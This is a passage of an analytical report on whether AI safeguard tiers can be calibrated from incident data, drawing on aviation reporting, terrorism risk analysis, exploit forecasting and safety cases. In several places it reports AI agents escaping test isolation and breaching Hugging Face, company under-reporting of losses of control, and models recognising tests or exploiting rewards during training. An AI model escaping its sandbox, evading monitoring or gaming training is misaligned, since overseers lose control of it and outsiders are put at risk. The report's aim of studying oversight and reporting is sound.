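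The auditor's independence matters because a thorough search for incidents makes the client look worse. In its October proposal, Anthropic suggested that a shared fund under state control should pay independent evaluators, so they don't depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI wants to separate yearly compliance audits from technical tests of whether the safeguards work. Checking the incident count falls between the two, and would go undone if a law assigned it to neither.

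### Public databases

Journalists and volunteers have counted AI incidents without a law requiring it. Stanford University's yearly AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% each year. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that documented harm is accelerating.

The incidents come largely from press reports, and there is no measure of exposure. The count grew 2.4-fold over those two years. If use of AI grew eightfold in that time, the number of incidents per use fell by 70%, and if use doubled, it rose by about a fifth. The count also depends on how interested journalists are in AI incidents. They had more reason to look for similar cases after the Hugging Face breach, so a jump in the 2026 figure would be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

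Williams and Scurrell believe the totals are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and reporting laws set high thresholds. The commercial explanation is convincing, and California's complaint against OpenAI provides a rough check on it for one company and one kind of event. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right and use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the cases it knew about. High legal thresholds explain less of the undercount, at least for 2023 and 2024, when neither SB 53 nor the European duties for general-purpose models had taken effect.

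Most incidents of the kind these databases collect are also irrelevant to safeguard tiers. Williams and Scurrell's examples include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and a fraud in which an employee sent $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake colleagues. Both are serious, but no developer's top tier is meant to prevent them. Press reports also rarely include the model version or which safeguards were on. The databases therefore can't show whether one tier works better than another, but they are good for finding types of harm nobody had thought of, and a researcher could use them to check whether official reports miss incidents the press has covered.

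### How many events a comparison needs

Suppose researchers had complete records for two tiers with equal exposure, similar models and similar users. If the stricter tier halved the rate of harm, it would account for one event for every two under the looser tier, or a third of the total. If it made no difference, it would account for half. The researchers therefore need enough events to distinguish a share of one third from a share of one half.

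With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (80% power), the total number of events they need is

*N* = (1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3))² / (1/2 − 1/3)² ≈ 68,

or about 70, with roughly 47 under the looser tier and 23 under the stricter one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The bottom line is the squared gap between the two shares, so a tier with a larger effect needs far fewer events. The waiting times below are for events that occur once a year or once a week in total across both tiers.

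| True reduction in the rate | Events needed | At one a year | At one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 380 | 380 years | 7 years |
| 50% | about 70 | 70 years | 16 months |
| 80% | about 15 | 15 years | 15 weeks |

Seventy years is far too long for models that developers replace every few months. Even the 15 years needed to test a very effective tier would span many generations of models and several rewrites of each company's policy. Incidents that meet California's definition may be rarer than one a year, so a study based on them would probably never finish.

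Safeguard failures are much more promising. If somebody gets past a filter about once a week, researchers could detect a halving of that rate within 16 months. If five developers each had one such failure a week and recorded it in the same way, pooling their data would shorten this to 14 weeks. This is the best argument for a common reporting form that includes near-misses. A tier that halved failures might still not prevent the most harmful ones, so researchers should weight each failure by the protections that remained, as nuclear analysts do.

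These figures assume ideal conditions. If the stricter tier covers only a fifth of the exposure, the number of events needed to detect a halving doubles to about 140. Events that share a cause raise it further, because the formula assumes independent events. If monitoring misses the same share of events in both tiers, the study takes longer but the comparison stays valid. But if monitoring catches 90% of failures under the stricter tier and 45% under the looser one, a true halving would not show up in the records, however many years of data the researchers had.

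OpenAI's alleged 80 or more losses of control would be enough to detect a halving of the rate if they were independent and split across two comparable sets of controls with equal exposure, but the 27 public ones would be too few. With either count, researchers would still need to know how many runs OpenAI carried out under each set of controls, which neither the complaint's totals nor the state's reporting form provides.

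### Confidential reports or public ones

Developers will not report weekly safeguard failures in useful detail if each report brings bad press or a lawsuit. Aviation had the same problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

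The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976 and still runs the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports, then publish many of them in a searchable public database. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if it is reported to NASA within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime.

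NASA's aviation reporting system now receives far more reports than the AI databases do, and pilots describe errors that no instrument would have recorded. But NASA warns against using the totals as rates. People choose whether to report, so the number of reports is only a minimum for the number of events. Aviation accident rates come from mandatory accident investigations combined with records of hours flown. Calibrating AI tiers would require voluntary reports to explain how safeguards fail. It would also require mandatory incident counts and records of how much the AI systems are used, because only these could show how often safeguards fail.

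Under California's law, the public can't see developers' incident reports, but the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, and reporting brings no immunity. NASA's system instead publishes accounts of incidents and withholds the reporter's name from the regulator. NASA's arrangement is better for research because outsiders can learn from a detailed account without knowing which company it concerns, while they can learn very little from a yearly total.

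The California lawsuit may make developers more cautious about what they disclose. By the state's account, OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to the attorney general's office, which then used it against the company in court. Other developers could conclude that searching their logs less carefully is safer. But the lawsuit concerns how OpenAI allegedly secured and monitored its tests, not its reporting of incidents. A promise of immunity for failures that injured outsiders would also be hard to defend. The aviation rule, which protects honest mistakes but not accidents, seems a sensible limit.

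There are also strong reasons to make reports public. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach only to a confidential office, Anthropic might not have started the search that uncovered its own breaches. Public reports also let outsiders check a company's account, and outside researchers have found incidents involving OpenAI's agents that the company had not announced. The legislature's reason for secrecy is that reports may contain details that threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but not a count of failures or the total number of runs.

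Aviation's model also fits AI imperfectly because its reports come from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics with their own licences to protect. Under SB 53, companies file the reports, and they have more to lose from a damaging report and lawyers to help word it. The closest equivalent to a pilot's report is one from a whistleblower. The law protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But those employees can use the channel only to report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, not an ordinary near-miss.

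A workable compromise would handle failure counts separately from accounts of individual incidents. Developers would have to send counts of defined safeguard failures, with the exposure and settings for each, to an independent body that could audit them and would publish rates in categories common to all companies. Engineers could report near-misses to the same body in confidence, with legal protection for honest mistakes, and it would release anonymous versions once the developer had fixed the flaw. Serious harm to outsiders would be made public promptly, with the company named. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers might still guess the source of some anonymous accounts, so the body would sometimes have to combine several cases or wait before publishing.

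## Attackers who adapt, and the forecasting of software exploits

Complete incident reports would let researchers calculate how often each tier has failed. To use that rate as a forecast, they must assume that future attempts will resemble past ones and that attempts are roughly independent, so that one success does not make the next more likely. Both assumptions nearly hold for car crashes and premature births, but neither holds for AI misuse, because attackers look for whatever works and tell one another when they find it.

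### How misuse breaks the assumptions

Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a day on a guarded model, and 1 in 1,000 succeeds. After 60 days, they have succeeded 6 times in 6,000 attempts, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.2%. Then someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Attempts rise to 1,000 a day, half of them succeed, and the developer takes three days to fix the problem. There are 1,500 successes in those three days, 250 times as many as in the previous 60. The average success rate over all 63 days is 17%, far from both the 0.1% before the jailbreak and the 50% after it.

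The success rate measured in the first 60 days was a correct estimate for periods when no jailbreak is public, but it didn't show how often jailbreaks appear or how long they last. Even a random sample of traffic can miss the days when a jailbreak is available. If a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, the optimistic end of Anthropic's forecast for ASL-3, there is a 35% chance that ten randomly chosen days will include none of those days.

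Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose that attempts succeed 1% of the time on one model, 5% on a second and 20% on a third. If attackers chose at random, about 9% of attempts would succeed. If they knew which model was weakest, 20% would succeed, and reducing the first model's rate from 1% to 0.1% would not prevent any of those successes.

Each new model also changes what an attack can achieve. A filter that fails just as often next year as it does now may let through far more harm, because the model behind it can do more. Recorded harm therefore mostly involves models weaker than the one a developer is about to release.

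### Brown and Cox on intelligent adversaries

Probabilistic risk assessment combines the probability of each step towards an accident, as in the nuclear precursor scores, with the size of the damage. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to terrorism, using the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × damage if it does.

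Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, saw "no fundamental difference" between judging probabilities for terrorists and judging them for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) set out to refute that claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

One of their objections is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, may learn of the estimate and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. He chooses the third, so neither of the two top-ranked attacks happens. A different attacker might trust the experts and choose the attack they ranked first, expecting it to succeed. That attack then always happens, even if the experts ranked the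 five at random.

Attackers can also discover things the defender doesn't know, so keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Concentrating the defense on one plan would reduce the deaths from that plan to 100,000, while protecting against both would reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the conventional method recommends concentrating on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't.

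The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from their figures. The last row assumes that the attacker picks A if both plans would work.

| What the attacker can find out | Protect against B only | Protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best if the attacker learns nothing, but it could lead to almost six times as many deaths as the defender expects. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means protecting against both.

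Another of their invented examples shows how a defence could increase harm. In past data, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, so the defender strengthens its protection against A. But skilled attackers had mostly used A, and unskilled ones had mostly used B. Both groups were about twice as successful with B as with A, at 91% against 50% for skilled attackers and 10% against 5% for unskilled ones. If the new defence drives everyone to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%, whereas the defender had predicted from the past data that it would fall to 11%.

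An AI developer could make the same mistake when comparing tiers. If skilled attackers concentrate on the strictly guarded model and amateurs on the loosely guarded one, the strict tier may have the higher failure rate even if its filters are better against both groups.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would scale. They also cited a military system for forecasting crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. A model that only projects the recent past forward misses every new conflict, yet an evaluation of the forecasting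 system that they quoted found that naive models could come close to those standards by relying on recent events and facts such as population size.

Brown and Cox's logic is correct. Their examples show that the conventional method can mislead, but they don't establish how often it does, and in the first row of the table the method gives the right answer. The objection about scale is also fair, because listing everything a real attacker might discover is much harder than listing three cases. Software security offers some evidence of how badly attackers' adaptation spoils forecasts in practice.

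### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. A group at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, oversees it, and the scores are free. Attackers are intelligent and adaptive, which could make their behaviour hard to forecast.

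*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2023) describes how the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was built. Four organisations supplied data from sensors around the world that recognise known attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors recorded exploitation attempts on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. Counting each flaw once for each day it was attacked gives 6.4 million observations. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw, so EPSS forecasts attempts rather than harm.

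The model uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, the vendor, and whether code for exploiting it is public. It combines many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on a year of data ending in October 2022, made forecasts on 1 December, and compared them with the attacks of the next 30 days. When they grouped flaws by forecast probability, the share of each group that attackers targeted closely matched that probability, which is outcome calibration in the sense used for weather forecasts.

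The EPSS forecasts had an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.016, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low". But attackers targeted only about 4% of flaws that month, so forecasting 4% for every flaw would also have scored low, at about 0.04. EPSS's error was about 60% lower than that, which is still impressive.

Many organisations instead decide what to fix using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Its scores are based on expert judgement and were never fitted to exploitation data. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares a common CVSS rule with EPSS version 4, setting the EPSS cut-off so that both catch about the same share of attacked flaws.

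| | Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of attacked flaws caught | 74.6% | About the same |
| Share of fixed flaws that attackers targeted | 6% | 47% |

The comparison is a reasonable test of the common practice of using severity to decide what to fix first, though it is a little unfair to CVSS, which is meant to describe how serious a flaw is and isn't meant to predict attacks.

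EPSS stays useful partly because its developers keep updating it. The scores change daily as new information arrives, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), and the developers periodically build a new model. Empirical Security reports that the third version's accuracy fell slightly in the two years before the fourth replaced it in March 2025.

The fifth and latest version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it a score of 0.633 for ranking attacked flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. These figures come from the developer, which also sells support for EPSS. The third version scored 0.78 in 2022 on what appears to be the same measure, but that figure isn't comparable because the developers have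 since added new kinds of attack data.

EPSS performs less well in independent tests. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took the 5% of newly published flaws ranked highest by EPSS version 4 and the 5% ranked highest by CVSS, using scores from 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of these flaws CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. Of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, CISA added 40, of which EPSS caught 16 and CVSS caught 5. Many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, but even the best possible choice among them would have raised the CVSS total to only 9. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but these numbers are too small to show which is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later added were in neither system's top 5%.

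*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) criticises EPSS more strongly. Of 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 in any monthly check before they were listed. However, good probability forecasts can produce such a result. If 10,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of attack and 100 each have an 80% chance, attackers will target about 200 from the first group and 80 from the second. About 71% of the attacked flaws will then have had a low score, even though every forecast was right.

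More seriously, 22.4% of the flaws had no score before they were listed. EPSS covers only published flaws, so it gives no warning of those that attackers find first. It also does not distinguish between rare and widespread exploitation. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all known exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations.

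Attackers could also make the forecasts self-defeating by switching to flaws with low scores, which defenders leave unfixed. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2023 but knew of no evidence that it was happening. One likely reason is that many attackers reuse public code against whatever they can reach, so a few who study the scores barely affect the total. If many attackers switched, the sensors could detect the change and the developers could retrain the model.

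EPSS is good evidence that the behaviour of adaptive attackers can be forecast over short periods. It doesn't address Brown and Cox's point about the effects of defences. It estimates which flaws attackers will try, not how many attacks a repair would prevent, since an attacker who finds one flaw fixed may use another.

### What AI misuse lacks

Every flaw that EPSS scores has a public identifier, so sensors in different countries can record attacks on it under the same name. Jailbreaks have no comparable shared catalogue. The EPSS developers see evidence of attempted attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, whereas the known agent breaches of 2026 are few enough to list in one table. The EPSS list also includes flaws that nobody attacks, so researchers can calculate what share of flaws are attacked, while AI incident databases have no such denominator.

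Sensors also show fairly clearly within 30 days whether anyone has attempted an exploit, although they can miss attacks they haven't been set up to detect. A biological attack, by contrast, might come years after the AI conversation that helped the attacker, and investigators might never connect the two. The sensors are also independent of the flawed software's maker, so a vendor can't improve its record by looking less carefully. But AI developers usually control the monitoring of their own models, and nobody sees what people do with models they run on their own computers.

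Finally, new software flaws tend to resemble old ones. When someone publishes code to exploit a flaw in a widely used product, forecasters can learn from hundreds of similar cases, but a model's new dangerous ability may have no precedent.

AI developers could still build a modest counterpart to software exploit forecasting. They could give each known jailbreak technique an identifier, record when it appears in their traffic, and forecast the chance that it will appear in the next 30 days. This would help them decide which techniques to block first. It would not forecast catastrophes, because there are no past outcomes to learn from.

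### Displacement to open-weight models

An attacker blocked by a strict tier can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that such models were about four months behind the frontier.

Suppose 100 people a year would each cause one harmful event with a model under its basic tier, and a strict tier stops 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 switch to an open-weight model and half of the 60 succeed, they cause 30 harmful events. Adding the 10 that still involve the protected model brings the total to 40. The strict tier has therefore reduced harm traced to the protected model by 90%, but total harm by only 60%.

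In general,

fall in total harm = fall in traced harm × (1 − share who switch × their success rate)

60% = 90% × (1 − 2/3 × 1/2).

The success rate depends on how capable the open-weight model is.

| Success rate of those who switch | Harm through the protected model | Harm through open-weight models | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 100% | 10 | 60 | 30% |

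If the second row describes the first four months after release and the third row describes the rest of the year, when open-weight models have caught up, total harm falls by 40% over the year. Much of the tier's value then lies in the delay, which gives defenders time to repair software or prepare in other ways. A general lag of four months may not apply to every danger. For example, the lag in biology could be longer if an open-weight developer removes material on viruses from its training data.

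In this example, displacement can reduce the benefit of a strict tier but not reverse it, because everyone who switches would have succeeded with the protected model anyway. The defence in Brown and Cox's example backfired because attackers moved to a method that worked better. A safeguard tier would backfire this way only if attackers had overlooked a better tool until the filters stopped them. That seems unlikely for most attackers, though some might find that a model without filters or monitoring suits them better.

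The developer can observe at most the 10 harmful events that involve its own model. To estimate the safeguards' effect on total harm, it could give one group of testers only open-weight models and give another group the same models plus the protected one. The difference in their success would show how much the protected model helps someone who is free to switch models. Repeating the test under each tier would show how much of that help the stricter safeguards remove.

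### Rates that remain estimable

Nobody can estimate a stable yearly rate of catastrophic misuse from records like these, but researchers could measure narrower rates, such as how often attackers get past one version of a filter on one version of a model during a month in which neither changes. A month contains few events, however. If a filter fails about once a week, a month has about four failures, and the 95% interval for the monthly rate runs from 1.1 to 10.2. A year has about 52 failures and a proportionally much narrower interval for the yearly rate, from 39 to 68, but it mixes several models and filters.

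Each estimate can also serve as a forecast for the next month. If a developer expects four failures, a steady rate would almost never produce fifteen. A developer that records fifteen should therefore look for a new attack or a fault in the filter, and discard older data that no longer apply. EPSS has the advantage that its developers can check every forecast within 30 days.

Conditional rates, which describe what happens after a particular event, can be useful even when nobody can predict the event. A developer can learn from past jailbreaks how quickly people adopt a published technique, how often it works, and how long a fix takes. In the example at the start of this section, the developer could not have known from any record that a jailbreak would appear on day 61. But with those three figures, the developer could have predicted about 500 successes for each day the jailbreak went unfixed.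 Fixing it in one day instead of three would have reduced the total from 1,506 to 506.

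## Whether tiers can be justified without calibration

Developers have to choose safeguards for their next model long before anyone could know how often those safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe. Some defend strict tiers anyway, because they understand how the protections work or because the harm would be too great to wait for it to happen. Critics of graded schemes say that untested levels mislead the people who rely on them, and some would replace levels with a separate safety argument for each system.

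### Known mechanisms and direct tests

Anthropic's case for ASL-3 rests largely on how the safeguards work. The classifiers block answers that a novice would need, and skilled testers find them hard to get past. People accept many precautions on this kind of evidence. Smith and Pell (2003) made the point as a joke in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They proposed that either the strictest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for such a trial, or people accept that common sense might apply "under exceptional circumstances".

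Parachutes are an exceptional case. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without one dies, while about 1 in 100,000 jumps with one is fatal. The harm has a single cause and follows within minutes, and no hidden difference between the two groups could explain so large a gap.

Few medical treatments work as clearly as a parachute, but doctors have often made the comparison. By early 2016, 35 papers had used it to defend a particular medical practice. Researchers had run, started or planned randomised trials of 22 of those practices. Six practices proved beneficial, five did not, and five had mixed results, while the other trials had stopped early or were unfinished. These results somewhat understate how often the comparison is apt, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt. The 13 untested practices included mechanical ventilation for injured lungs, which may well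 be as clearly effective as a parachute. Still, a specialist's confidence in the comparison was clearly a poor guide to whether a treatment worked. Smith and Pell also give hormone replacement therapy as a warning. Women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies, but randomised trials found that it increased heart disease.

Some AI safeguards have an effect as large as a parachute's on the step they act on. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, stopped nearly all of the automated jailbreak prompts that worked without them. But this test doesn't show how much harm the classifiers prevent, because a blocked attacker, unlike someone falling from an aircraft, has other options, such as a new jailbreak or another company's model.

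Isolation from the internet has an even simpler mechanism, since an agent without a connection cannot attack anyone outside. Yet several of the 2026 breaches happened because of a connection nobody had intended. A developer who knows the mechanism can predict what a protection will do if it is in place and working, but someone still has to check that it is.

Defenders of the mechanism argument have a good reply to anyone who demands a trial. ENTtoday (2019) summarises a later study that randomised people to jump with or without a parachute and found no significant benefit, because the participants would only jump from small aircraft parked on the ground. Ethical trials of AI safeguards could fail in the same way, because they would expose hardly anyone to real danger. If such a trial found no difference in harm, we would still know little about a filter's value against determined criminals.

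### Precaution when the harm is catastrophic

A second defence is that some harms are too large to wait for. If an epidemic would be the first clear evidence that a tier is too weak, a developer has to act before it has that evidence. Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having shown that the model needed it. In December 2025, OpenAI was likewise planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, applied a milder version to regulation, calling for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

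A calculation with invented figures shows why the argument is strong. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a strict tier costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of one. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance without the tier is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the two seem equally likely. The average is 5.5 in 10,000, so halving it prevents an expected loss of

$1 trillion × 0.00055 × 1/2 = $275 million a year.

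The tier is worth adopting, even though it would not be if the lower figure were known to be right. When the harm is large enough, the higher figure accounts for most of the average, so not knowing which figure is right is a reason to adopt the tier.

The same figures show that the argument gives little guidance on how strict the safeguards should be. Suppose a stricter tier would cost another $200 million and halve the remaining risk. It would prevent an expected loss of only $137.5 million, so the developer should stop at the first tier. If the catastrophe would instead cost $2 trillion, the developer should adopt both. The choice between tiers therefore depends on the size of the harm, its probability, and how much each tier reduces that probability. Calibration was supposed to supply the last of these. Someone who refuses to estimate it can use precaution to defend any tier, including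 one that blocks most legitimate biology.

British safety law offers a way to set strictness without waiting for accidents. It requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, points out that fixed levels fit this rule badly. Engineers choose a safety integrity level when they write the specification, but they learn what is practicable only later, when they compare designs and costs. The rule also requires them to reduce the risk further if technology makes that cheaper. An AI developer could follow it by comparing safeguards on cost and test results before each release, instead of stopping once it meets a tier's requirements. Anthropic's newest classifiers need far less computation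 than earlier ones, and a change like that should prompt such a review.

Precaution is also not always a reason to adopt a tier, since meeting the tier's requirements can be what allows a developer to release a dangerous model. If the protections might not work and the harm would be catastrophic, keeping the model inside the company is more cautious. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer that cites precaution therefore has to say what it is comparing the tier with. Precaution is a much better reason to choose a strict tier over a loose one than to believe that a strict tier makes release safe.

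A developer that has to act early should still collect data afterwards. Failed filters and escaped agents are far more common than catastrophes, and the developer can learn from them while the precaution is in force.

### False confidence and misplaced effort

Critics of integrity levels worry about how people rely on them. Redmill describes a false argument, which he takes from the engineers Hamilton and Rees, in which a customer asks for a SIL 3 system, the supplier follows the SIL 3 process, and the supplier concludes that it has built a SIL 3 system. The supplier has shown only that it followed the process, which experts assigned to the level by judgement. John McDermid doubted that stricter processes produce more reliable software. He and a colleague, Lindsay, also objected that the standards gave little guidance on assessing whether a system had reached its level.

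A label can also direct effort to the wrong property. Redmill gives the example of an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power during routine testing. Restarting it took about an hour, during which controllers had no radar and only an old radio link to the pilots. A SIL concerns how rarely a system fails, but here the speed of recovery mattered at least as much. He adds that a protective system can create hazards, as when a fire extinguisher discharges into a room full of people. Because deducing a level looks simple, he thinks it encourages some engineers to neglect the thorough analysis the level should depend on.

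The AI record contains a similar mismatch, since most of the known agent breaches of 2026 occurred in testing, often with the release classifiers off. A reader who knew only that a model was in a strict tier could easily have assumed that it was strictly controlled throughout. Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it.

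These criticisms show how levels can mislead, but not how often they do or whether engineers would do better without them. Redmill gives examples of misuse but doesn't count accidents. A supplier with no prescribed process might do less, especially under commercial pressure. Redmill considers levels useful and doesn't propose abandoning them. He calls them not indispensable because a SIL is shorthand for a tolerable failure rate, and an engineer could work from that rate directly.

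That last argument does not apply to AI. SIL 2 stands for a failure rate, which engineers would still have if regulators abolished the level. Anthropic never set a numerical target for ASL-3, so abolishing it would leave only the list of protections and the description of the dangerous capability. An AI developer would therefore lose more by dropping its levels than a railway supplier would, but outsiders also learn less from its levels.

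### A safety case for each system

A safety case replaces the general label with an argument about one system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Habli and colleagues proposed such arguments for software in 2010 to narrow what they call the "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate.

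The method's worked example is the software of an air-to-air missile, which must not launch too early. The argument begins with that requirement and divides it into smaller claims. Two different software components each have to prevent a premature launch, so neither needs to be as reliable as the whole. This works only if the components are different enough not to fail together, so the argument has to support that claim separately. Tests and a mathematical analysis then support the claims about each component. Finally, process evidence gives reasons to trust the tests, for example that the testers were independent of the designers and ran the final version of the code. This evidence supports particular test results and does not substitute for a failure rate.

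For an AI model, the main claim might be that a novice cannot get usable help with a biological weapon. Separate branches of the argument would cover the filters, theft of the model's weights, and abuse of vetted accounts. A branch without evidence would be easy to spot, whereas a tier can omit a route to harm without anyone noticing. The method would also have suited the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. A case for that test would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet, and the unauthorised access in May would have contradicted that claim weeks before the attack.

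OpenAI moved towards this approach after the breach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways as they gain abilities.

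The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating from their training data and track whether models recognise that they are in a test. Other models would attack the training environment's isolation to find gaps. Records of agents' actions would go into storage that nobody can alter, and live monitoring would pause a run before it led to harm. The guidelines do not cover deployment, either internally or to customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety-case process and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release.

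Most of these guidelines are sensible, and several directly address what went wrong in July. But a list of good practices is closer to a tier than to a safety case. To make a safety case, OpenAI would have to state how much risk it accepts from a training run and show why these practices keep the risk below that level.

Even a complete safety case depends on judgement. Habli and colleagues accept that deciding whether the evidence is sufficient will always be subjective, and they present no failure data to show that systems with safety cases are safer. They also warn that companies rarely publish successful cases, which contain commercial secrets, and that developers tend to treat a worked example as the approved way to comply, so a safety case can become another form to fill in. The best protection against this is a reviewer who looks for flaws and for evidence against the claim. OpenAI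 says that its own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the reviewers it names are not outsiders.

Levels can still be useful alongside safety cases. Britain's defence standard for safety management requires an argument "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system", so the requirement is graded by risk. An AI tier could likewise set how strong the argument must be and who must review it, while the safety case would set out which protections to use.

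### The price of doubt

Any argument of this kind leaves some doubt, and the doubt can matter more than the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate how much the doubt matters in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They consider an expert who judges a system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when someone needs it. The expert will say only that this probability is at most *y*, with confidence 1 − *x*, so *x* is the expert's doubt.

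To find the highest expected failure probability that fits this statement, assume the worst in both cases. If the claim is true, the failure probability is as high as the claim allows, which is *y*. If the claim is false, the system fails every time, so the probability is 1. Weighting the two cases by the expert's confidence gives

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For an expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.0001. The bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101, so the expert can safely plan only for a failure probability of about 1 in 100. To plan for 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure of the original claim.

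Strengthening the claim barely lowers the bound. If the developer added protections until the expert was 99% sure of 1 in a million, the bound would still be 0.01. Cutting the expert's doubt from 1% to 0.1% while keeping the claim at 1 in 10,000 would lower the bound to 0.0011. A developer may therefore gain less from adding layers to a tier than from spending the same effort finding out whether the existing layers work.

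The bound is deliberately pessimistic. If the system would fail only 1 time in 100 when the claim is false, the expected failure probability is about 0.0002, not 0.0101. For AI filters, though, a near-worst case is plausible. If a universal jailbreak would let half of all attempts through, and the expert thinks there is a 1% chance that one is in circulation, the expected failure probability is about 0.005.

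Evidence of successful operation lowers the bound quickly. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' formula to the expert who starts 99% sure of 1 in 10,000.

| Demands without a failure | Highest expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 50 | 0.00017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 |

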